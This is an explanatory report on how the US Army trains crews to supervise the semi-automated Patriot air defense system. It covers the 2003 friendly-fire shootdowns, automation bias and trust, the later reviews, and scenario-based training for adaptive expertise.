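# Training crews to supervise automated weapons, from the Patriot reforms to military AI

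## How people supervise automated air defense

Automated air defense systems use radar and software to find aircraft and missiles, sort them by type and guide interceptor missiles toward them. Some can also fire without a human command. The soldiers who operate these systems spend much of their time watching them, and their job is to catch and overrule mistakes. Researchers call this supervisory control, in which the machine runs the process while a person sets goals, watches and steps in when needed.

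Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, has had a mode of this kind since the 1980s. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. Soldiers call a mistaken attack on their own or allied forces friendly fire, and military documents also call it fratricide. The two losses led the Army to ask what people need to know and practice before they take charge of a weapon that can operate largely on its own.

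### The battery and its crew

Patriot began as a defense against aircraft, and later upgrades let it engage ballistic missiles as well. According to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, 18 countries have or have agreed to buy the system. A battery, the basic firing unit, has a radar, a generator, radio masts, six to eight launchers and about 90 soldiers. In 2003 it could fire two kinds of interceptor. The older PAC-2 explodes near its target. The newer PAC-3 has to hit its target and carries a radar seeker to find it at the end of the flight.

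A Patriot crew of three fights the battle from the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes their jobs, based on observations of units in training. The tactical control officer, usually a lieutenant or a warrant officer (a technical specialist promoted from the ranks), normally decides whether to fire. This officer also has to protect friendly aircraft in the sector, keep the airspace orders in the computer up to date and talk to headquarters. The tactical control assistant switches the launchers from "standby" to "operate" and presses the "engage" switch. A sergeant normally holds that post, but most of those observed were more junior, and one was a private. The communications operator handles reports and keeps the log, and is technically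 not an air defender.

Several batteries answer to a battalion, whose control center is called the Information and Coordination Central. A tactical director runs the air battle there with an assistant. The center coordinates the batteries but has only a limited ability to operate their equipment remotely (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*). The tactical director therefore acts mainly by giving orders to other crews, which mattered in the second shootdown. An Air Force authority above the battalion grants permission to engage.

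### From detection to launch

An engagement starts when the radar detects an object and the software begins to follow it as a "track." The software compares the track's flight profile with stored criteria and classifies it, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radars). Patriot also sends a coded radio signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. The result appears on the crew's screens as a symbol. The crew is then supposed to consider information the computer lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and apply the rules of engagement, which set out when crews may fire.

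In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. A crew that is too slow or confused to act will therefore let a missile launch in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. In either mode, the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that one of the contractor's engineers told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, and in a nuclear war its users would have accepted a great deal of risk. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and clutter. Hawley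 calls its logic "brittle," meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous cases badly, and complains that automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

The Army first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, and engagements of that kind move too fast and are too complex for a person to control each step. Crews switched to automatic, and the Army came out of the war confident in it. Automatic mode is risky around friendly aircraft, but missile defense needs it, and Hawley does not argue for getting rid of it.

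### The two shootdowns of 2003

Shortly before three in the morning local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query to the track and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

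Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach battalion only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The British board concluded that if they had held fire, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it. But the Army had trained them to engage early and to trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*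 (2004) reported that US investigators also found that the crew had followed the rules.

In response, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire, so people could check again before any launch. This arrangement was in place when the next accident happened.

On April 2, 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track that Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so they would fire at a hostile track as soon as a launcher was available, without a further order. Hawley thinks that the tactical director either did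 not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. With no ballistic missile to find, the PAC-3's seeker found one of the F/A-18s, and the missile killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a somewhat different account. According to its summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and alerted the battalion center, which made the same mistake. A second battery, closer to the front, then also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the other crews more confident, and the center ordered two missiles launched. The accounts disagree about whether the first error was a phantom track or a misread aircraft, and about whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley, who worked on the Army's later study of the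 accidents, explains the mechanism, which the official summary left open. Investigators may have recorded the "ready" order as a launch order because it had that effect. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight, but Central Command later decided against any punishment.

Patriot made 11 engagements in that campaign, two against friendly aircraft, which it hit, and nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight of the missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and judged the missile defense as a whole "a substantial success." Two in 11 is an alarming share of engagements, but the rate at which Patriot mistook friendly aircraft for enemies was much lower. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the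 30 days, past some 60 Patriot units, so the radars had perhaps millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The board argued that even a very small error rate causes deaths at that volume, and that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit a campaign with 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

Air defenses still shoot down friendly aircraft. On March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es during combat with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The command did not name the weapon and was still investigating the cause, so the case can't yet be counted as another failure of automation.

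### What a supervisor has to do

The crew in the control station gives instructions to a computer and receives information back from it, rather than steering the radar beam or flying the missile directly. Drzymala and colleagues divided supervisory control in air defense into five abilities: understanding how the mission, the system's settings and one's own role fit together; setting the system up for the mission; reading its data correctly; responding properly to what the data mean; and adapting when conditions are new. Pressing "engage" uses only some of these abilities. Supervisory problems can begin hours before any track appears, for example when a battery goes on duty without the right IFF codes.

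Most of these abilities depend on situation awareness. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) uses the researcher Mica Endsley's definition, which is perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw its track but did not understand that it was a friendly jet with a dead transponder, or foresee that it would soon change its path as it came in to land. Supervisors who lose track of the system's mode also cannot predict its next action, which is how Hawley explains the order to bring the launchers to ready.

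### Trust and reliance

People in this field use "trust" in a narrow sense. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as the attitude that an agent, here a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, and it depends on workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill as well as on trust. Reliance can therefore change even when trust does not. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. A crew could have trusted the system as much as before, but the order removed its freedom to rely on the system for an engagement.

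The distinction matters for training because a course may change how soldiers feel about a system without changing what they do at the console. Lee and See also discuss calibration, which is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Researchers measure it in several ways.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. In a 1997 article that gave the field much of its vocabulary, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance misuse and neglect or underuse disuse. They argued that misuse leads people to monitor poorly and make biased decisions. Lee and See add that it usually involves unknowingly violating an assumption behind the automation. Patriot fits that description closely, because its engagement logic was built for a place where nearly everything was hostile, and crews used it in Iraq, where nearly everything was friendly. Hawley reports that the Army's inquiries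 identified misuse by crews as a major contributor to the shootdowns.

Attributing this to the crews is a little unfair, though, since they did not choose the logic, the criteria or the doctrine. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, so that the operator's job becomes whatever is left over. Patriot comes close to this, since it got its automatic mode partly because the Safeguard logic was already available.

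Disuse often starts with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley traced many of these to designers who ignore the base rate, which is how often the thing to be detected actually occurs. In 2003, there were 41,000 sorties and nine real missiles. Suppose the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so about four in five would have been wrong. Crews whose alarms are usually false learn to ignore them, even when one is real.

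In air defense, disuse could be as deadly as misuse. Hawley gives the example of a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. Operators who do not trust the automation and insist on approving every step would fall behind and let some through. Hawley thinks the Air Force's restriction took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to call higher command before a ballistic missile hits. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the restriction did no harm, but whoever imposed it could not have known that would happen.

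### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency, one of two habits of mind that commonly lead to misuse, means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, usually after a long run of success. Hawley saw it in the Army as an organization after 1991. Anecdotal reports from the Gulf War described near misses against friendly aircraft in automatic mode, but there was no accident, and the Army took this as proof that the system was reliable. It then cut its crews' experience level and training. A crew that inherits this confidence has little reason to question the system's classifications.

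Automation bias occurs when a person making a decision accepts the machine's recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. Hawley and colleagues contrast it with "positive human control," in which a decision to shoot or hold fire comes from conscious problem solving. By that standard, an operator who presses the switch in semi-automatic mode but only agrees with the symbol may exercise no more control than one who does nothing in automatic mode.

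The F/A-18 case, as Central Command described it, is a clearer example than the Tornado case. Operators at three control stations treated their agreement as confirmation, although all three were drawing on Patriot equipment and a fault common to that equipment could mislead them all. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did look for a second piece of evidence, an IFF reply, but the lack of one supported the wrong answer. Without a wider air picture, they had little else to check in a minute.

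### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued from industrial process control that automation may expand the problems with human operators rather than remove them. Designers automate the work they know how to specify and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Routine work with the machine gives little practice at handling these rare, hard cases, because the operator mostly watches correct results instead of exercising judgment all day as in a manual system. When such a case occurs, the operator has to take over with less recent practice and little time to work out what is going on.

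The Army automates air defense because automation should do the job better than people can, but then keeps people in place to catch its mistakes. Hawley and colleagues call this a Catch-22. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to get vigilance at the right time out of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

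Simulators can let a crew practice more emergencies in an afternoon than it would meet in years, but Hawley is cautious about them. The extreme situations that most require a skilled person are also the hardest to reproduce, and routine training does not always build the skills they demand. Hawley had set out the general warnings for air defense in an unpublished 1992 paper. Twelve years later he found a copy on the desk of a lead technical specialist in the Army's investigation, who told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

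## Finding out what crews lack: the Patriot reviews after 2003

The Army had to find out what Patriot crews lacked before it could retrain them, and several organizations soon began investigating. Army boards of inquiry reconstructed the two shootdowns. The Air Force ran its own investigation, and the Arms Control Association, a nonprofit group in Washington, reported that the Army Inspector General was also studying Patriot's performance. A Defense Science Board task force heard from the Air Force and the Inspector General during its inquiry from August 2003 to June 2004. Its charter covered training, doctrine and personnel management as well as equipment, according to the board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005). The Army Research Laboratory started last, in 2004, after Major General Vane asked his question about boredom and panic.

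### The board of inquiry

The Army board's reports are classified, but Hawley (2007) quotes some of their main phrases in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for making equipment fit the people who use it.) The board criticized training that emphasized "rote drills" over high-level judgment. It considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such basic training, and it told the Army to reconsider how much expertise the system requires. It also criticized a "fascination with and blind faith in technology."

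Hawley explains that units drilled for the air battle much as they drilled for packing up, moving and setting up their equipment, tasks where one fixed sequence is usually right. Evaluators then graded crews on the same drills. Crews who did well believed they were ready for combat, and so did their commanders.

These short extracts were chosen by someone who agreed with them, so they don't show how the board weighed training against other causes. The Defense Science Board does support the central complaint, saying in its public summary that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software.

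### The Patriot Vigilance project

Vane already had the details of the two incidents from the boards, but he wanted to know how air defense had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. He was also worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation." Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent the summer and fall of 2004 studying the question, in work that became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. They read the boards' documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate. In October they gave Vane an account that traced the causes back to decades before the war.

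In Hawley's account, Patriot's engineers gave little thought to what the automation left for operators to do, whether people could do it or how to train them for it. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers looked for technical fixes but never fully solved the problem, and the test results were not incorporated into operator training, tactics or unit procedures. Hawley leaves open whether users never heard about the faults or heard about them and did little. After the 1991 Gulf War, the air defense branch's culture encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army trained them by drill and put inexperienced soldiers in key crew positions. Hawley believes that by the time the Iraq War began in 2003, these conditions had made crews likely to do whatever the system recommended.

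The account is plausible, but it is a case study that works backward from the outcomes of two incidents. Crews with the same software, drills and culture also fought nine engagements against real missiles, and without a comparison group the study could not show how much each cause contributed. The Defense Science Board finished its own inquiry four months before the laboratory briefed Vane and came to similar conclusions, but this is only a partial check because the board had heard from some of the same Army officials.

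The laboratory recommended that the Army rethink the automation and the operators' role so that soldiers, not the system, made the final decision to fire, and that it develop more effective crews. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley says the team deliberately wrote "expertise" instead of "training" in the recommendation about crews, because more of the usual training would not teach them to think critically about a developing situation. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, and simulators that could present "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises." An unbriefed surprise is an event that trainers put into a scenario without warning the crew, such as a wrong classification by the system.

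### Warnings the Army already had

Little of this was new. In 1992, while working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss, Hawley tried and failed to persuade the developers of Patriot and its training to be cautious about automatic mode. He wrote his unpublished paper to focus the argument, summarizing the existing research on people and automation and applying it to air defense. The project ended that year and Hawley moved on to other work. The Army Research Laboratory published a version of the paper in 2005, two years after the shootdowns.

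Hawley's warning is better evidence than an explanation written afterward, because he wrote it 11 years before the events and could not have fitted it to them. But he warned about kinds of error, and he concedes that his field is very weak at predicting how many errors will happen or when.

The Army's own test reports also contained hints. Around 2006, the officer who represented Patriot's users in the Army's development system asked how 20 years of MANPRINT work had missed the problems that Hawley's team was describing. The team reviewed assessments going back to the mid-1980s. Most dealt with controls, displays and symbols, and relied on questionnaires and interviews. Some of the failings of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier tests, but they were usually called isolated training issues that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed. The assessments never mentioned well-known accidents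 in comparable systems, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant or the USS Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Crews had complained about the training equipment even before Patriot entered service. Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)*, describe an operational test reported in 1982, in which crews tried the simulation tapes for the system's built-in trainer. The crews found many errors, including signals that they had selected the wrong targets, and said the tapes were no use for training console operators. The trainer could not freeze or replay an engagement and gave no automatic feedback on performance, so instructors could not easily show a crew where its reasoning had gone wrong.

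### Job and task analysis

Hawley and colleagues put inadequate job and task analysis first in their list of "Training Demons," the practices that ruin instruction. The Army uses job and task analysis to decide what to teach. Analysts divide a unit's mission into jobs, the jobs into tasks, and the tasks into steps. Course designers then base their learning objectives and methods on the tasks. This work is part of front-end analysis, which also covers who needs training, when and where they should get it, and whether training is the right remedy.

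Patriot's original task for fighting an air battle had 10 steps and 109 sub-steps, according to Brooks and colleagues. The sub-steps were actions such as monitoring, identifying, verifying and reporting. One step, that the leader "assures no friendly casualties," described a result but not how to achieve it. In one sub-step, the crew had to confirm that they had been trained in identification procedures, but not check whether they still understood them. The Army kept upgrading Patriot's software and missiles but did not keep the task analysis up to date.

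Adding new buttons and displays to the old list would not have been enough. A list of steps mostly describes what to do when the computer's picture of the sky is correct, but a supervisor has to judge whether that picture is correct. The right decision may be to hold fire and keep looking, which is hard to write as a step. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed their rules and could have scored well on a checklist.

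The standard method has other weaknesses for a system like this one. Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, point out that dividing a mission into tasks removes each task from its context. The analysis may record that two soldiers have to coordinate without examining how they do it. Situation awareness depends on context, so both it and the training meant to produce it end up vaguely defined.

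Cobb's team, from the Army Research Institute and its contractors, worked at the request of the commandant of the Air Defense School. They looked for a ready-made alternative to the Army's standard analysis and found none, so they kept it and added two parts. The first analyzed the crew rather than the individual soldier. Interviewers asked how crews detect and correct errors, who coordinates the crew, and whether another member steps in to question what is happening. The second examined expertise. Interviewers asked operators to describe an unpredictable event, how they had recognized and handled it, and what they had needed to know.

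The team then tried the method on Patriot's existing air battle course. *Alternative Front End Analysis for Automated Complex Systems* (Drzymala, Buehner and colleagues, 2015) reports an apparent lack of formal training in key team skills, including situation awareness. Crews picked up teamwork as a by-product of repeated exercises. They could also pass evaluations and certifications without understanding the "why's" behind their actions, because evaluators graded performance and did not consistently test what crew members knew. The board of inquiry had said something similar a decade earlier.

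The experts the team interviewed already knew what was missing, but the old analysis had no place to record it, so it never became a training requirement. The study did not test whether crews trained to the new requirements would make fewer mistakes. It also identified experts by their service on deployments or in combat theaters, rather than by measuring their skill.

When the team applied the method to the Army's next air defense network, which was still in development, there were no experienced operators to interview, so the team had to rely on draft manuals, task lists and what Patriot crews had said. Drzymala and her co-authors advise waiting to analyze expertise on a new system until some people have learned to use it, at least in simulators and tests. If the system has no close predecessor, its first crews will therefore start training before anyone knows much about what an expert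 does.

### Training or design?

The reviews agree that training was poor but disagree on how much it mattered. The Defense Science Board listed identification equipment first among the shortfalls. Mode IV, the coded IFF signal that coalition forces relied on, "performed very poorly," as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second shortfall was poor communication between air defense systems, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone." The board also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Better training for Patriot crews would not have prevented that mistake, so the identification problem extended beyond them.

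Working IFF equipment might well have saved the Tornado. It would have helped the F/A-18 less if Hawley is right that the crews were looking at a false missile track, because a false track has no transponder to answer an IFF query.

How much training could have helped also depends on how long the crews had to decide. According to the British investigators, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, but Hawley says it had less than 10 seconds. In 10 seconds even an expert could do little at the console, so the useful training would have been for the hours before, when the battery was going on duty without the right codes. A minute would have left the crew at least some time to question the symbol.

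Training is also hard to separate from design, because a crew can only practice interventions that the system allows, and automatic mode allowed few. It is just as hard to separate from command climate. Soldiers learned in training to trust the system without question, but even a skeptical crew would have served under commanders who expected it to engage early.

The closest thing to an experiment was the Army's 2006 test of Post-Deployment Build 6, or PDB-6, a software version meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. The test also included a new battalion fire coordination center, modeled on the combat information centers of Navy cruisers, to give the people making firing decisions a better view of the air battle. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent," which suggests that software and information were not the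 whole problem.

The crews in this test were badly prepared, however. Hawley and Mares wrote that the progress of their training "sounded an alarm." The unit completed its training events without reaching the performance goals, and test staff rewrote some scenarios to work around the crews' weaknesses. Hawley says that poor preparation makes it impossible to tell whether a failure comes from the system or from the people. The test therefore shows that better software and a better air picture were not enough for poorly trained crews, but not whether well-trained crews would have coped.

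Training problems were also easier to ignore than faults in equipment. If a test reveals a hardware or software fault, the program manager must produce a "get well" plan before the Army will release the system to units, and the Army's independent evaluator checks progress. The evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands that run the schools and units. It could tell them about a training problem, but they did not have to answer. The request to release PDB-6 mostly left out the human failures in the test. So when developers called a design weakness a training issue, no one was obliged to fix it.

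By 2017 Hawley had become more doubtful about training itself. He still wanted more and better training, but wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. People are poor at staying alert for hours and at maintaining the broad awareness they need to intervene well. He concluded that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation."

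If that is correct, the Army should not count on training to make up for a design that misclassifies aircraft. But Hawley reached this view by watching crews who, by his own account, never got the training he recommended. His experience is good evidence that the Army's actual practice does not produce reliable supervisors, but weaker evidence about what a fully trained crew could do.

### What has changed

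The Army changed the system's design first, replacing the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley reports in the Armed Forces Journal that such changes altered how crews used the system and so created new training needs, which mildly surprised the laboratory's team.

The team also tested training meant to build expertise with the Air Defense School, using new lessons, stand-alone simulators and experienced soldiers as instructors. Hawley describes the results as positive but gives no figures. Afterward units could acquire the simulators, but the Army did little to adopt the new way of teaching, which the team thought mattered most. Around the same time J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, said the latest Patriot test had shown a need for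 expertise "that exceeds the current Army training standard." The Army's own evaluators had earlier reached the same conclusion about PDB-6.

In his 2017 account, Hawley credits the Army with several improvements. It now accepts that the system is not always right, which he considers perhaps the most important change. It has added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. Training includes incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach students how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications.

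But most of the changes were additions to old courses. The Army had not made training much longer, and it still moved people out of the crew positions before they became fully proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews met situations they had not trained for.

Ten months later, Graves and colleagues reported similar findings in a study for the Army Research Institute, based on their own interviews with 25 trainers and leaders at the Air Defense School and 30 from operational units and their headquarters. They write that most air defenders still learned more technical knowledge of the system than decision-making and problem solving. The branch's leaders recognized that new soldiers need complex cognitive skills, and the school had approved the revised front-end analysis in 2014 for use on the Patriot course.

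By then, the Army had clearly adopted one part of the Defense Science Board's advice. Before a Patriot battalion went overseas, an outside team tested its crews in simulated air battles and added plausible situations the crews had not seen before, sometimes at short notice. Everyday training in the batteries was less consistent. The soldiers who ran it did so as an extra duty, and many had little or no preparation for teaching.

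## Choosing between fixed drills and adaptive expertise

Patriot crews need drills for much of their work, so after 2003 the Army had to decide where drilling should stop. Psychologists distinguish routine expertise, which is fast, correct performance of known procedures in familiar conditions, from adaptive expertise, which is the ability to recognize that a situation falls outside the procedures and work out what to do. Hatano and Inagaki (1984) developed the distinction in *Two Courses of Expertise* while studying how children learn to solve problems in a field through experience, often with few explicit rules to start from. Hawley and Mares (2007) applied it to air defense in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, a guide for battalion commanders and their training officers.

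Drills work well for teaching a crew to set up a battery, because the steps come in a fixed order and an evaluator can judge the result by counting minutes and errors. In an air battle, the right next step depends on what the crew sees, and several responses can work equally well. A crew that doubts a track might repeat the identification query, call battalion or stop the system from engaging. Grading the crew against a checklist with one fixed sequence would penalize sensible decisions.

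Some tasks are routine even in the control station. Drill is a good way to teach crews how to move the launchers from standby to operate, but deciding whether to do so at a given moment requires knowledge of the air picture and the system's mode.

### From facts to judgment

Hawley and colleagues use the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's three phases of learning. In accretion, the learner collects facts, such as what each symbol on the screen means. Tuning turns the facts into skill through long practice under a coach. In restructuring, the learner compares cases, explores the subject in depth and rebuilds their understanding of it. Ordinary training can provide accretion and tuning, but restructuring requires reflection, so it happens mostly in private study and professional education. The whole process takes thousands of hours.

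Restructuring produces a better mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system works. Someone with a good model can predict what an action will do, while someone without one follows instructions and copes until something unexpected happens. In the F/A-18 case, a drilled operator could carry out the order to bring the launchers to ready, but one with a good model would also have foreseen the launch that followed.

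Trainees whose instructors don't explain how the system works will make up their own explanation. A new soldier might assume that a missile symbol means the radar has recognized a missile, when the software has only matched a flight profile to its stored criteria. Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias came second to last, at 3.0, although the warrant officers, who tend to know the system best, worried about it more than others did. These are opinions from a small group, but they suggest that soldiers may need to understand the system before they can see how easily it could mislead them.

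A good mental model also helps people decide quickly. Hawley and Mares draw on research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experts under time pressure rarely compare a list of options. They notice a set of cues, recognize a pattern from earlier experience and think of the action that went with it. They then use their mental model to check that the action would work. This is fast, but it depends on which patterns the expert has seen. A crew that has only seen missile symbols on real missiles has learned a single response to them.

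In a 2001 paper that Hawley and colleagues summarize, Klein and Pierce called the result of too much drill "experiosclerosis," in which crews mistake fluency in the routines for readiness, as Patriot crews had before 2003. The Army's "crawl, walk, run" method makes training harder in stages, and Klein and Pierce criticized instructors' use of it to keep trainees from making errors. People learn quickly from failure, and a crew that never fails in training doesn't build the mental models it needs to solve problems. They thought most crews could become adaptive but most would not. The Navy had reached a similar view of drill after the USS Vincennes shootdown. It concluded from more than 10 years of research that operators of its Aegis air defense system needed practice in adapting their decisions to ambiguous situations.

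### Building a scenario around a false missile

Hawley and colleagues argue that for a job like this, "the scenario is the curriculum." Soldiers learn what the simulated battle makes them do, so trainers have to decide what they want to teach before they write the scenario. A false missile track, like the one Hawley blames for the loss of the F/A-18, can illustrate the steps.

Suppose the task analysis shows that crews must recognize when a track labeled as a missile may not be one. The designer turns this skill into a specific objective. When the battery is in automatic mode and a track has a ballistic missile symbol but its data do not fit, the crew should stop the system from firing at it and look for evidence from outside Patriot, while staying ready to engage if the missile proves to be real.

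The scenario then needs a triggering event, something that calls for the skill. The track could appear in midair, with no launch point, while two friendly jets cross the sector on their way home. A neighboring battery could also report a missile, because the same interference affects its radar. Nobody warns the crew, so the false track is the kind of surprise the Defense Science Board wanted. The neighbor's report tests whether the crew will mistake a shared error for independent confirmation.

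Next, the designer chooses measures, which describe behavior clearly enough that an evaluator can say whether it happened. "Puts the track on hold before a launcher becomes ready" and "asks battalion whether any other kind of sensor saw a launch" are clear enough, but "shows good awareness" is too vague.

A standard then sets how well the crew has to perform. It might include a time limit, but a crew could meet it by holding fire on every track. Hawley and colleagues therefore want standards for the whole job as well as for single tasks. In this scenario, the crew might have to hold fire on the false track and still engage two real missiles that arrive a minute later.

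If the crew fires at the false track, the instructor has to find out why. Perhaps nobody looked at the track's data, or someone looked but saw nothing odd, or someone was suspicious but didn't know how to stop an automatic launch. Each failure needs different instruction. The instructor should explain the error at once, in what the Army calls an after-action review, and let the crew try again. A crew that held fire only because it was slow also needs correction, even though its result looks right.

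### How scenarios go wrong

Hawley and colleagues say that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognize it and start to game it. They give no data for that number, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb. Graves and colleagues saw that when crews did badly in a simulated battle, trainers repeated it with little or no change, and the crews tended to repeat the steps they had used before. The aim was to do it right, "not necessarily understanding why it was right."

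Abnormal events can also become routine when a training program repeats them, a warning Hawley and colleagues take from the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Trainees then learn each event as one more fault they know how to handle, instead of as an example of what else might go wrong. Patriot instructors now teach incidents like those of 2003, and crews could easily become good at spotting a descending Tornado with a failed transponder but miss a different kind of error.

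Hawley and Mares therefore want trainers to treat the 2003 errors as examples of a larger class of errors. A drill based on the false missile would change the cause, the symbol and the right answer from one run to the next. In some runs the odd-looking track should be a real missile, because crews would learn to ignore strange tracks if every one turned out to be false. Hawley and Mares say operators have to find a path between "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust," which also means adjusting their trust to the system's errors.

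Practice without a coach can also teach crews the wrong lesson. Hawley and colleagues saw units run scenarios with little supervision, which they call free play. In free play, a crew can agree with the system throughout, do well because the system happened to be right, and conclude that agreeing is good tactics. In deliberate practice, the crew works on particular skills with an expert who watches closely and gives frequent feedback.

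Free play and poor task analysis are two of the eight "Training Demons" on the laboratory's list. The other six are:

- planning around simulators and training fads before deciding what people need to practice
- moving everyone through a course at the same fixed pace
- teaching about the job instead of how to do it
- setting vague standards, or standards for single tasks only
- neglecting the after-action review
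- trusting folk wisdom such as "Everybody's a trainer"

Hawley and colleagues based the list on watching Army training and did not measure how much harm each practice does. Most of these errors would spoil any course, but free play and narrow standards seem especially dangerous for supervisors of automation, because both let a crew succeed without questioning the machine.

Even demanding exercises may offer little practice in judgment. Graves and colleagues watched the outside team that tests Patriot battalions before they deploy. The team ran three or four simulated battles a day, each 20 to 45 minutes long. Apart from prioritizing tasks, crews faced a real decision only once or twice a day. Mission-specific rules of engagement reduced the number further by replacing some decisions with a fixed procedure or a request for permission.

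### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves and colleagues tried to give crews more of these decisions to make in a desktop course, the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer. They asked 26 experienced air defenders at the Air Defense School what kinds of events force a crew to think. They drew nine situations from the answers, including a wrong classification, a mass attack by aircraft and a launcher fault during a battle. They set the course in a fictional war in the southeastern United States and used weapons data from open sources to keep it unclassified.

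A soldier taking the course sees a series of still radar pictures. A single page lists the relevant data under headings soldiers know from Army planning: mission, enemy, terrain, troops and time. The soldier chooses an action or ranks several, then marks the facts that most influenced the choice.

The course has five modules. The first has three decisions, with feedback after each. The second has four, and a soldier who scores badly can reconsider. The last three are harder and withhold most of the feedback. If a soldier's choices differ greatly from the experts', the story moves toward a catastrophe, and the soldier then gets another try. The course follows the crawl, walk, run pattern but lets people fail, which answers much of Klein and Pierce's objection.

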